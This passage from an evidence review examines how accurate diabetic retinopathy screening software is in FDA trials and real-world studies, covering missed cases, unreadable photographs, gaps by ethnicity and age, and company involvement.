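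The IDx-DR trial also recorded signs of other eye diseases. Eleven of the 819 participants had an enlarged optic cup (the hollow in the optic nerve head), which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. Another 26 had drusen or wasting of the layer beneath the retina, which can be signs of age-related macular degeneration, and it did not flag 13 of them. IDx-DR looks only for diabetic disease, so these are not errors by the trial's definition.

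### Who got no result

The IDx-DR analysis left out 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. For 33 of them the software could not use the photographs, even after retakes and eye drops. The other 40 had no completed grade from the reading centre.

Abràmoff and colleagues tested how much the 40 ungraded people could affect the results by assuming that the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% (76.7–84.2%) and specificity to 89.8%. The assumption is extreme, but the calculation leaves out the 33 people with unreadable photographs, ten of whom had more-than-mild DR.

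If the clinic refers everyone without a result, as the label advises when retesting isn't possible, those ten count as detected. Sensitivity is then 183 of 208, or 88.0%, but specificity falls to 86.3% because 23 people without the condition are referred too. If the clinic sends all 33 people without a result home, sensitivity falls to 83.2%.

Nearly half of the people left out of the analysis (35 of 73) had a cloudy lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of the people analysed. Black participants were also more likely to be left out (34 of 265, or 13%) than other participants (39 of 627, or 6%).

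Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference in race between the people analysed and those left out. But a simple test comparing Black participants with everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.001, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The published table combines unreadable photographs with missing grades, so readers can't tell which caused the gap. Cataracts or age might explain part of it.

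In the FDA analysis of the EyeArt trial, unreadable photographs left the software without a result for 10 of 188 eyes with more-than-mild DR (5.3%), compared with 25 of 1,093 eyes without it (2.3%). Counting those ten eyes as misses lowers sensitivity from 94.4% to 89.4%. In the full trial, the share of graded eyes with a result rose from 87.4% to 97.4% after operators used eye drops to dilate the pupils of people whose first photographs had failed.

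AEYE-DS had the highest imageability, over 99% in AEYE-1, but this figure excludes some participants. The published percentages are consistent with 462 of 466 people getting a result, while the study population was 517. So only four of the 55 people missing from the accuracy figures seem to have had unreadable photographs. Most of the other 51 probably lacked a usable grade from the reading centre, though Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say only that staff could not screen a small number of patients.

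The handheld LumineticsGo trial left 52 people out of its analysis, 40% of whom were 65 or over, compared with 19% of the people analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues found a sensitivity of 64.5% (220 of 341 eyes) and a specificity of 83.9% in a worst-case analysis that counted every unreadable eye as an error. In practice the software recommends referral when it can't read a photograph, so the worst-case analysis overstates how much disease a clinic would miss.

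The 220 correctly flagged eyes in that calculation are hard to reconcile with the main sensitivity result of 79.6%. Out of the 311 diseased eyes with a result, they would give a sensitivity of 71%. The main analysis resampled the data to give advanced disease the weight expected in the target population, which could account for some of the difference. But the article doesn't explain the gap, so the 79.6% is less certain than its confidence bound reflects.

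### Why the results cannot be ranked

The trials do not establish that AEYE-DS is more sensitive than IDx-DR, although Dvey-Aharon and colleagues conclude that it is, at 93% against 86–87%, after comparing the two on the same model of tabletop camera. AEYE-1 had only 57 people with more-than-mild DR, and three more misses would have lowered AEYE-DS's sensitivity to 87.7%, about the same as IDx-DR's. The two confidence intervals overlap for most of their length. For specificity, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues use IDx-DR's unadjusted 89.5%. With the adjusted 90.7%, AEYE-DS's advantage shrinks from about two percentage points to less than one.

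Differences in disease severity could produce a gap this large even between identical systems. Suppose a system finds every case at level 43 or above and 80% of cases at level 35. Its sensitivity is 90% if half of all cases are at level 35, but 84% if four-fifths are. In the LumineticsGo trial, 78% of the eyes with retinopathy at level 35 or worse were at level 35, which made high sensitivity hard to achieve.

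All of IDx-DR's participants came from primary care, while 275 of the 655 people in EyeArt's FDA analysis came from ophthalmology centres. The EyeArt participants most like an ordinary American clinic's patients, those enrolled in sequence at primary care sites, numbered only 45. EyeArt found all 11 affected eyes in that group, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 74% to 100%.

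The results also depend on whether a trial counts eyes or people. In the LumineticsGo trial, sensitivity was 79.6% by eye and 81.5% by person. Specificity fell from 88.4% by eye to 82.2% by person, because a false alarm in either eye is enough to refer a healthy person. EyeArt's specificity of 85.0% is by eye and would probably be lower by person.

The same patient can get a different result when photographed again. In a separate study of EyeArt, three operators photographed the same people, and the three results for more-than-mild DR agreed in 90.3% of eyes. For AEYE-DS, results from three operators agreed in 98% of comparisons with the tabletop camera and 95% (39 of 41) with the handheld one. These studies were small, and agreement also depends on the mix of patients, since results are most likely to change in eyes close to the operating threshold.

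The trial figures also apply to particular versions of the software. According to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*, Eyenuk tested its 2023 version partly on data from the same 655 people.

### Can a cheaper camera make up for missed cases?

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that LumineticsGo could find more disease than IDx-DR in the population as a whole, because more clinics can afford the handheld camera. Their argument uses a measure called population achieved sensitivity. If the disease is equally common among people with and without access to screening, it simplifies to

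share of all cases found = share of people reached × imageability × sensitivity

Imageability times sensitivity is 0.961 × 0.872 = 0.838 for IDx-DR and 0.958 × 0.815 = 0.781 for the handheld LumineticsGo. The ratio is 1.07, so LumineticsGo finds more cases if it reaches over 7% more people. The confidence interval for this break-even point is 2% to 15%. Abràmoff and colleagues expect LumineticsGo to exceed it easily, because clinics already have thousands of RetinaVue cameras, compared with hundreds of IDx-DR systems.

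This argument holds for a clinic that would otherwise offer no screening, but not for one that replaces a tabletop camera with a handheld one, because it would reach the same patients and miss more of their disease. The measure also excludes false alarms. Among 1,000 people without more-than-mild DR who get a result, LumineticsGo would wrongly flag about 178 and IDx-DR about 93. Where specialist appointments are scarce, those extra referrals could delay care for people who need it.

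AEYE-DS reached 92% and 93% sensitivity with the handheld Aurora, so a handheld camera does not always mean low sensitivity. But 39% of people in the LumineticsGo trial had more-than-mild DR, compared with about 12% in the AEYE-DS studies, and their average HbA1c was 10.0%, compared with about 8.3%. The results therefore can't show whether the difference in sensitivity came from the camera, the software or the patients.

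### Why laboratory sensitivity was higher

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, and Abràmoff and colleagues give three reasons why sensitivity was lower in the trial.

First, the trial's reference photographs covered a wider area of the retina, so graders could find disease that lay outside the software's images. The reference photographs were also in stereo, which let graders recognise swelling without exudates. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same flat images that the software received. Second, experienced photographers took the reference photographs, while clinic staff took the images for the software. Third, the trial enrolled people before anyone knew their results, which left less room to select clear-cut cases.

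The LumineticsGo trial offers a direct test of the first reason, because the reading centre graded each eye in two ways. The software had a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 88.4% against the grades from wide-field photographs and OCT, and 97.3% and 82.7% against the grades from the handheld photographs alone. The software and its photographs were the same in both comparisons, so changing the reference standard was enough to move sensitivity by almost 18 percentage points. A change of that size could more than account for a gap like IDx-DR's, but the standard may not have caused all of that gap, since the photographers and patients had changed as well.

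This is a reason to be careful with any sensitivity near 97% measured against grades of the software's own images. Such a figure shows how well the software finds disease that an expert could see in the photograph, and leaves out disease that the photograph doesn't show.

Abràmoff and colleagues concluded from the same trial that LumineticsGo outperforms the most experienced experts reading the same images. The software was more sensitive, as the graders found only 67.2% of affected eyes from the handheld photographs, but the graders' specificity was 99.8%, compared with 88.4% for the software. The graders flagged an eye only when they were nearly certain. If they had referred doubtful eyes too, they would have found more disease and raised more false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show that the software is better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones.

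Ophthalmologists who examine patients in person also do poorly against a wide-field standard. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Lim and colleagues compared EyeArt with ophthalmologists' dilated examinations of 521 people from the EyeArt trial. According to the review *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care*, EyeArt detected 96% of cases of more-than-mild DR with 88% specificity, while the ophthalmologists detected 27% with 99% specificity. The ophthalmologists also missed a few cases of vision-threatening disease, while EyeArt missed none.

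These results make a sensitivity of 87% look respectable, since the usual alternative is an eye examination. But they probably exaggerate how much treatable disease doctors overlook. A reading centre searches enlarged photographs for every small haemorrhage, while a doctor in a busy clinic may see a few and not record the eye as having moderate disease.

### Company involvement

IDx funded its own trial, and two of the paper's five authors, including Abràmoff, listed the company as an affiliation. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, also funded the handheld trial. Three of the EyeArt trial's authors work for Eyenuk, according to Lim and colleagues' comparison, though the US National Institutes of Health also supported the research. Zack Dvey-Aharon, lead author of the AEYE-DS paper, is the manufacturer's contact in its FDA application, and his co-author Ahava Stein is the consultant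 who handled the application.

The trials had safeguards that would have made it difficult for a company to change the number of cases its product found. In both IDx trials, an outside contractor held the locked software and the results, which the company could not access until the data were final. In all the trials, graders at independent reading centres assessed the photographs without knowing the software's results.

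Companies have more influence over which patients and figures a paper emphasises. The AEYE-DS paper omits the lower sensitivity with OCT that AEYE Health had reported to the FDA. It also gives LumineticsGo's sensitivity for vision-threatening DR as 76.6% "in patients", but that figure comes from 46 of 60 eyes. The LumineticsGo paper describes its participants as representative of Americans with diabetes, although 39% of those analysed had more-than-mild DR, twice the share among IDx-DR's ordinary recruits.

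## How accurate are the systems in routine screening?

Unlike the FDA trials, two independent studies compared several systems on the same photographs from routine screening. The systems tested in clinics for American veterans found between 51% and 86% of the cases they should have flagged, while those tested in London found between 84% and 99%. Much of the difference arises because the American study counted mild DR and unreadable photographs as cases. Every London system flagged more than 95% of people with the more advanced grades of retinopathy, but two missed a fifth of those who had both mild retinopathy and disease at the macula.

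### Seven unnamed systems and 23,724 veterans

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from 34,901 screening visits in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Five companies supplied seven algorithms on locked computers with no internet connection. Each algorithm classified every visit by whether the patient needed an eye examination. The researchers compared the results with the grades that optometrists and ophthalmologists at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had given at the time. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%.

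These lower sensitivities can't be compared directly with those from the FDA trials, because more kinds of visits counted as needing referral. The VA refers anyone with DR, even a single microaneurysm, and the researchers also counted unreadable photographs as cases to refer. Of the 8,465 visits that the systems should have flagged, 3,861 (46%) had unreadable photographs, 3,321 (39%) had mild DR, and only 1,283 (15%) had moderate or worse disease. A system could flag every visit with moderate or worse disease and still have a low overall sensitivity.

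In Seattle, 30% of visits should have been flagged, twice Atlanta's 15%. Almost all of the difference came from unreadable photographs, which accounted for 16.2% of visits in Seattle and 2.5% in Atlanta. DR itself was about equally common, at 13.7% and 12.3%, although Lee and colleagues treat the difference as one in how common DR was. Atlanta's staff had extensive training, dilated every patient's pupils and retook poor photographs, while Seattle's staff did not routinely dilate. A negative result was also more reliable in Atlanta, with a negative predictive value of 91% to 98%, depending on the system, against 78% to 91% in Seattle.

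Specialists regraded 735 visits, a sample with extra cases of serious disease, to compare the systems with the VA's own graders. Against the specialists' grades, the VA graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only algorithm G came close on both, with 80.5% and 81.3%. Algorithms E and F had higher sensitivity (92.7% each) but raised more false alarms. For moderate or worse DR in readable photographs, the VA graders missed no cases. E, F and G did about as well, while A, B and C were significantly worse.

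Algorithm A missed 25.6% of the proliferative cases. That percentage and the published p-value are consistent with 11 missed cases out of 43, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 41%. Even a 14% miss rate would be a serious failure, since the human graders flagged every proliferative case.

Hospitals can't act on that result because Lee and colleagues had promised the companies anonymity. One of the seven algorithms had FDA clearance. It must have been EyeArt, the only product from these five companies that the FDA had cleared by then, but the paper does not reveal which letter stood for it. The VA clinics used a Topcon camera that EyeArt's label did not cover, so the study did not test EyeArt as the FDA had cleared it.

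The researchers also estimated that the VA could pay $15.14 to $18.06 per visit for E, F or G and break even. This assumes that the software clears some visits and ophthalmologists read the rest, spending ten minutes on each. G had the highest value, although it found fewer cases than E or F, because the calculation counts the doctor's time saved on every visit a system clears but not the disease it misses. A buyer would have to set a minimum sensitivity first, as Lee and colleagues did for moderate or worse DR.

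### Eight named systems in London

Rudnicka and colleagues reported results for each product by name. They used 1.2 million photographs of 126,365 people from consecutive visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. The software ran on the research team's secure server without access to the human grades, and no company had used these photographs for training. Staff had dilated the patients' pupils and taken at least two photographs of each eye. The reference standard was the programme's final grade for the worse eye, which involved up to three graders.

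The table shows the percentage of visits that each system flagged, by final human grade. R1M1, R2 and R3 are the referable grades, so their percentages are sensitivities. M1 means maculopathy, or signs of diabetic disease near the centre of the macula. The R2 and R3 columns include people with and without maculopathy. The last column covers all 201,438 visits with complete grades, including 5,622 that the graders found unreadable.

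| System | No DR (R0M0) | Mild DR, no maculopathy (R1M0) | Mild DR with maculopathy (R1M1) | Moderate to severe (R2) | Proliferative (R3) | All referable | All non-referable | Passed to human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 131,669 | 39,668 | 18,620 | 3,881 | 1,978 | 24,479 | 171,337 | 201,438 |
| NEC | 61.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 26.4% | 84.5% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
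| EyeCheckup AI | 50.6% | 91.9% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 13.2% | 66.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 38.9% | 60.8% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 54.3% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 4.3% | 44.1% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 46.1% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

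The systems were tested on the same photographs, so some comparisons are straightforward. EyeArt found more referable disease than EyeCheckup and raised fewer false alarms. OphtAI beat DRISTi on both measures, as MONA and Remidio did Retmarker. These rankings apply to referable disease as a whole, and DRISTi was better than OphtAI at finding proliferative disease. The choice between NEC, EyeArt, OphtAI, Remidio and MONA depends on how many visits a programme's graders can handle. NEC found 0.5 percentage points more referable disease than EyeArt, but it sent nearly three-quarters of all visits to human graders, compared with less than half for EyeArt.

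### Mild retinopathy with maculopathy

Patients with R1M1 made up 76% of the referable cases, so each system's overall sensitivity depends mostly on how many of them it detects. Retmarker and MONA each missed more than 3,700 of these patients.

Part of the explanation is that graders knew each patient's visual acuity and the software did not. A microaneurysm near the centre of the macula counts as maculopathy only if vision is reduced, so in a photograph an eye with this kind of maculopathy can look the same as one with harmless mild DR, which MONA and Retmarker often clear. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted everyone with vision of 6/12 or worse as positive, the lowest sensitivity for R1M1 rose from 79.5% to 83.6%. At that sensitivity about one in six cases is still missed, so visual acuity explains only some of the problem.

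The vision rule also increased the share of visits passed to graders. Rudnicka and colleagues call the increase slight, but the lowest share among the eight systems rose from 23% to 35%. For MONA, this means at least 50% more grading.

Most of the missed patients did not need urgent treatment. Among the 18,887 referable cases with good vision, each system missed 5 to 24 that the programme had referred urgently to hospital for DR, and another 6 to 56 that it had referred to an eye department. The programme had sent most of the other missed patients for further photographs after one, three or six months. If the software had cleared them, they would have waited a year or more.

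### Comparison with human graders

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems found R2 and R3 at least as well as primary graders, the people who read each set of photographs first. That conclusion depends on comparing the systems with the graders' decisions about which cases were referable. The graders called 95.4% of R2 cases and 95.8% of R3 cases referable, and every system flagged at least that many. But the systems flag any sign of DR, and the graders noticed some DR in 99.4% of R2 cases and 98.4% of R3 cases.

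The higher pair of figures is the fairer comparison for triage. According to *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025), a second grader in England reads every image set in which the first saw any DR, so a primary grader who calls a proliferative eye "mild" still sends the images for a second reading. By this standard, only NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup matched the graders on R2, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi on R3.

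A screening programme's accuracy can also differ from that of the software it uses. Macdonald and colleagues point out that human graders who review images after the software may be swayed by its answer if they know it. If the software flags many healthy people and the graders trust it too much, hospital referrals could rise even though humans make the final decision. A test on old photographs can't measure this effect.

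### Which false positives are mistakes?

The eight systems flagged between 13.5% and 69.5% of people without referable disease. Many of the people flagged had DR that was below the English referral threshold. Of the roughly 23,000 non-referable visits that MONA flagged, 76% were by people with mild DR (R1M0), compared with 32% for NEC. Graders saw no DR in most of the people NEC falsely flagged.

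Flagging a patient graded R1M0 (background retinopathy without maculopathy) at ETDRS level 35 would have counted as a correct detection in an FDA trial. The false-positive rate among people with no diabetic retinopathy is therefore a better measure of real errors, and it ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%.

The effect on sensitivity is just as large. Retmarker found 97% of R2 and R3 cases in London and 84% of all referable cases. If any DR counts as disease, as it does at the VA, the same outputs give a sensitivity of 60%. Across all eight systems, sensitivity for any DR would range from 59% to 97%, which is much closer to the American results than the published range of 84% to 99%.

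Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between versions of a product. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* reported a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% for version 2.0 in more than 100,000 American visits. In London, version 3.0.0 had a sensitivity of 98.2% and a specificity of 60.2%. The newer version is not necessarily better or worse, because the referral standards differed and a lower operating threshold alone would raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Six of the eight London systems came with a second, stricter threshold, which produced fewer false alarms but missed more referable disease.

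### Results by ethnicity, age and deprivation

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems performed equitably across population groups. Their results for grades R2 and R3 support this, since each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, though it varied by up to seven points in comparisons involving older patients.

The study's preset equity standard covered only R3. It allowed the lower confidence limits for the three main ethnic groups to differ by at most one percentage point, and the researchers used it to decide how many visits they needed. Some of the gaps between groups are much wider for referable DR as a whole. The table leaves out visits with unreadable photographs.

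| System | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, South Asian | Sensitivity, Black | Sensitivity, age 45–59 | Sensitivity, age 75+ | False positives, White | False positives, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 97.9% | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 96.4% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
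| OphtAI | 92.4% | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 85.2% | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 86.4% | 83.9% | 86.8% | 88.9% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% | 88.4% | 82.2% | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.6% | 84.0% | 86.7% | 76.2% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 82.8% | 80.3% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 32.5% | 23.6% |

DRISTi and Retmarker were each about seven percentage points less sensitive in Black patients than in White patients, and OphtAI was five points less sensitive. Chance can't explain these gaps, because the confidence intervals are far apart. DRISTi's, for example, was 90.3% to 91.7% for White patients and 82.8% to 84.9% for Black patients. Out of 1,000 people with referable DR in each group, DRISTi would miss about 90 White patients and 161 Black patients. These differences seem inequitable, even though most of the missed disease was R1M1 and not the more dangerous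 grades.

The false-positive rates suggest a cause for the gap in two of the three systems. DRISTi and Retmarker flagged fewer Black patients whether or not they had referable disease, so their scores may run lower in this group while the operating threshold is the same for everyone. If so, a lower threshold for some photographs might close the gap but would raise more false alarms. OphtAI seems to have a different problem. It detected a smaller share of the disease in Black patients and also raised slightly more false alarms, so it was worse at distinguishing patients with referable disease from those without it.

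Differences in the mix of disease could explain part of the gap, since overall sensitivity will be lower in a group where R1M1 makes up more of the referable cases. But they are unlikely to explain all of it. MONA had about the same overall sensitivity as Retmarker and the same weakness on R1M1, yet it found a slightly higher share of the referable disease in Black patients than in White ones, so a large gap is avoidable.

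Age made a bigger difference for some products. MONA found 86.7% of referable cases among people aged 45 to 59 but 76.2% among those aged 75 and over. DRISTi's sensitivity was slightly higher in the oldest group, but it also flagged 66.4% of the people in that group who had no referable disease. Cataracts and small pupils are common in old age and make photographs harder for human graders to read too. Primary graders called 96.3% of active proliferative disease referable in patients aged 45 to 59 and 88.5% in those aged 75 and over.

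Rudnicka and colleagues ranked neighbourhoods into fifths by deprivation and found no systematic difference in accuracy between them. North East London is one of the most deprived areas in the country, and between 30% and 48% of each ethnic group lived in the most deprived fifth, so the study is strong evidence about poorer patients who attend screening.

### The companies that stayed out

Most of the invited companies did not take part in either test. Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies and promised them anonymity, but five took part. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 and gave them 15 months to submit software, and eight did.

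Companies missing from the London results include Digital Diagnostics (IDx-DR), Google and its sister company Verily, Thirona (RetCAD), EyRis (SELENA+) and iHealthScreen (iPredict). AEYE Health was invited to the American comparison but did not take part. So of the four products the FDA has cleared, only EyeArt has been through either comparison. Airdoc and Retina-AI Health took part in the American test, whose results were anonymized, but not in the London one.

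The London team invited firms that might hold the right European certificate, and some may not have taken part because they lacked it. Rudnicka and colleagues also suggest that some vendors may have feared poor results, and that those who joined may have trained their software on populations similar to the one tested. Either would make the published range look better than the market as a whole. A screening programme could avoid this problem by buying only from companies that take part in such tests.

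### When the software gives no result

Accuracy figures usually cover only the people who got a result, and a German study shows how much this can leave out. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested IDx-DR and RetCAD on 1,716 patients at a specialist diabetes centre. Staff took the photographs without dilating drops. An ophthalmologist then dilated each patient's pupils and examined the retina to provide the reference standard.

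IDx-DR gave a result for only 1,145 patients (66.7%). Staff could not get any retinal photographs of 98 patients and got incomplete sets for 35 more, and the software rejected the photographs of another 438. Patients with more-than-mild DR were more likely to get no result (130 of 313, or 42%) than the others (31%).

RetCAD scores each eye from 0 to 5 even if the photograph is poor, so the researchers could also test a lower threshold than the manufacturer's. The table shows sensitivity for more-than-mild DR under three ways of treating patients without a result. Sensitivity under the third can be calculated from the published percentages.

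| System | Patients with a result | Sensitivity among them | Sensitivity if no result counts as a miss | Sensitivity if no result means referral | Patients to refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 1,145 | 90.2% | 52.7% | 94.2% | 900 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 1,618 | 70.4% | 60.1% | 74.8% | 369 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 1,618 | 93.6% | 79.9% | 94.6% | 766 |

The 52.7% for IDx-DR would apply only to a clinic that sends home everyone without a result. A clinic that follows the American label would retest or refer them, and would reach about 94%. But 900 of the 1,716 patients would then need an ophthalmologist, 571 of them because the system gave no result. Eye drops would probably have made many of the photographs usable, as they did in the IDx-DR trial, where nearly a quarter of participants needed them. The German centre also screened children as young as six, whom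 the American label excludes.

Lowering RetCAD's threshold cut the number of severe cases it would have missed from 13 to 2. Because Poschkamp and colleagues chose the new threshold and measured its accuracy on the same patients, the threshold would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They also warn that the best threshold may differ elsewhere. RetCAD's AUC was 0.915 at both thresholds, so the software ranked patients well, but the original threshold was too high for this clinic.

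The same problem is less visible in the London results. The published percentages imply that EyeArt sent about 95% of the 5,622 unreadable visits to human graders, while MONA sent only about 37% and cleared the rest. MONA may have read some photographs that people could not, but nobody can confirm that from the photographs. In the English programme, patients with unreadable photographs get another kind of examination, which they miss if a system clears them. MONA's headline sensitivity of 84.2% excludes these cases. If they count as cases to flag, its sensitivity falls to 75.2%, and to 59.1% among people aged 75 and over.

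### When nobody checks the negatives

A clinic that uses screening software normally sends only patients who test positive to a specialist, so it can't measure sensitivity, because nobody learns how many of the cleared patients had the disease. *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of screening with AEYE-DS in an Israeli endocrinology clinic. An operator with no eye-care background took the photographs, and 245 of 256 patients (95.7%) got a result without dilating drops. The software flagged 76 people, and 34 of them had the follow-up examination at the hospital's own retina clinic. Four needed injections or laser treatment.

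The study is good evidence that a beginner can take usable photographs, but it doesn't show whether the results were accurate. The software flagged about 30% of patients, more than the roughly 19% that the AEYE-DS trials would predict for their own participants. An endocrinology clinic may see more advanced diabetes, or the software may have raised more false alarms with the Topcon NW500, a camera the FDA has not cleared for use with AEYE-DS. Either explanation is possible, because 42 of the 76 people flagged have no examination on record.

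Checking a sample of the negatives helps only if the analysis adjusts for the fraction checked. Suppose software flags 87 of 100 people with the disease and misses 13. A specialist examines everyone flagged and a random 10% of those cleared, so one of the 13 missed cases probably comes to light. Counting only the people examined gives a sensitivity of 87 out of 88, or 99%. Each negative in the sample represents ten patients, so the correct estimate is 87 out of 97, or 90%. This is close to the true 87%, but one more missed case in the sample would have lowered it to 81%.

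In London, the programme's second graders read everyone in whom the first grader saw DR but only 10% of the rest. The unchecked patients stayed in the analysis as healthy, so any disease the first grader missed in them entered the reference standard as "no DR". The software's result counted as a false positive if it flagged such a patient and as correct if it missed the disease too. The first grader was marked correct in both cases, which is why Rudnicka and colleagues say their comparison favours the human graders.

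This error is probably modest. Rudnicka and colleagues cite earlier work in which human graders missed 2% to 4% of referable cases. If graders missed 3% here, about 760 referable cases would have been recorded as healthy. Depending on how many of those cases each system flagged, true sensitivity would be between 95.3% and 98.3% for EyeArt and between 81.2% and 84.2% for Retmarker. The large differences between systems would remain.

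### A perfect score from 25 cases

In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026) tested DAIRET, the version of Retmarker sold in Italy, on 1,051 adults at a hospital diabetes clinic in Lombardy. The software flagged 271 people (25.8%), including all 25 with moderate DR, so its reported sensitivity for referable DR was 100%. No participants had severe or proliferative disease, because patients with known DR were already under specialist care.

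With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86.3%. Another 33 patients had no complete grade from the ophthalmologist, and the software had graded 15 of them negative. If one of those 15 had referable disease, sensitivity would be 96.2%, and if all 15 did, it would be 62.5%. Assuming that all 15 had it is extreme, but the records of two mentioned DR without giving its severity.

The Italian result is compatible with the London one. Retmarker's main weakness in London was mild retinopathy with maculopathy, and the Italian ophthalmologist did not grade the macula separately. A patient with mild retinopathy and an exudate near the centre of the macula would have counted as non-referable, so clearing that patient would not have counted as an error. The two studies are easier to compare on DR of any severity, for which sensitivity was 59.5% for DAIRET and 60% for Retmarker in London.

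One ophthalmologist graded all the patients from the same undilated photographs that the software analyzed. Such a reference standard can raise measured sensitivity by many percentage points, as in the LumineticsGo trial.

Only 25 of the 271 people flagged had referable disease. Among the 161 flagged patients with no DR, the ophthalmologist noted another abnormality of the retina or optic nerve in 35, which may have deserved an examination anyway. In Italy, specificity was lower in patients under 65 than in older ones (70.0% against 82.2%), whereas in London, Retmarker's false alarms rose steeply after 75. The cameras, the use of eye drops and probably the software versions differed, so a hospital can't assume that a system will have the same weaknesses there as at another hospital.

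### Pooled estimates

Meta-analyses combine many such studies into one average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of regulator-approved deep learning systems* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of approved products, and *Diagnostic Accuracy of EyeArt for Fundus-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), by the same team, examined a single product. Leaving out laboratory prototypes makes an average more relevant to a clinic, but the pooled studies may still differ in their referral thresholds, reference standards and rules for unreadable photographs.

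*Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) included only prospective studies in real clinics and concluded that the systems distinguish well between people with and without disease. But too few studies reported several grades of DR or macular oedema to analyse these separately, and London's results varied most for such patients. Few studies came from low-income countries.

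An earlier review of real-world studies, by Uy and colleagues, also found high sensitivity and specificity, but according to AJMC (2023), every study in it had an unclear or high risk of bias. Averaging results across studies reduces chance errors, but if most of the studies leave out unreadable photographs or unchecked negatives, the average will be biased in the same direction.

Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices* reports that 19% of 36 approved AI tools for eye images had no peer-reviewed data on accuracy or outcomes. The review, by researchers at Moorfields and University College London, included tools for diseases other than diabetic retinopathy.

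## What do the systems miss or wrongly flag, and why?

Retinal screening software misses disease when the photograph doesn't show it or shows only a faint sign. It raises false alarms when something else looks like a lesion of diabetic retinopathy. Poor photographs cause both kinds of error, and when a system doesn't grade them, the patient gets no result. Better training may help software recognise a faint vessel, but it can't help it detect swelling that the camera didn't record.

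### Swelling that a flat photograph doesn't show

A single photograph doesn't show depth, so software has to infer macular oedema from exudates and can miss a swollen macula that has no exudates. Exudates can also remain after the swelling has gone, causing false alarms.

Oedema accounted for six of the eight cases of vision-threatening DR that a deep learning system missed among Indigenous Australians, according to *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*. In seven of the eight, the system still reported more-than-mild DR, so the patient would have been referred, though less urgently. A retina specialist who graded only the same photographs also saw no vision-threatening disease in seven of the eight.

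Other human graders also have difficulty detecting macular oedema in photographs. In *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases*, trained graders and ophthalmologists read 300 photographs, and macular oedema accounted for 59% of the referable DR cases they missed. The graders, ophthalmologists and software all misread some of the same photographs. In the IDx-DR trial, reading-centre graders recognised only six of the 19 cases of central macular oedema that OCT found, even with stereo photographs.

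The photograph therefore seems to be the main limit on detecting oedema. Scanning everyone with OCT would find more of it, but this is too expensive and hard to organise for most screening programmes. Scanning only the people the software flags is cheaper and would identify false alarms, but it would miss oedema in people the software has cleared.

A system could at least flag eyes in which the macula can't be assessed. The one in the Australian study flagged 66.7% of the eyes that the reference graders considered impossible to assess for oedema, and gave an answer for the other third. The retina specialist recognised fewer of these eyes, 52.6%.

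### Lesions outside the frame

A standard photograph covers only the central part of the retina, so it can miss haemorrhages and new vessels farther out. This helps explain why the handheld LumineticsGo system's sensitivity was almost 18 percentage points lower when measured against wide-field photographs and OCT than when measured against its own images. Some of the difference came from oedema.

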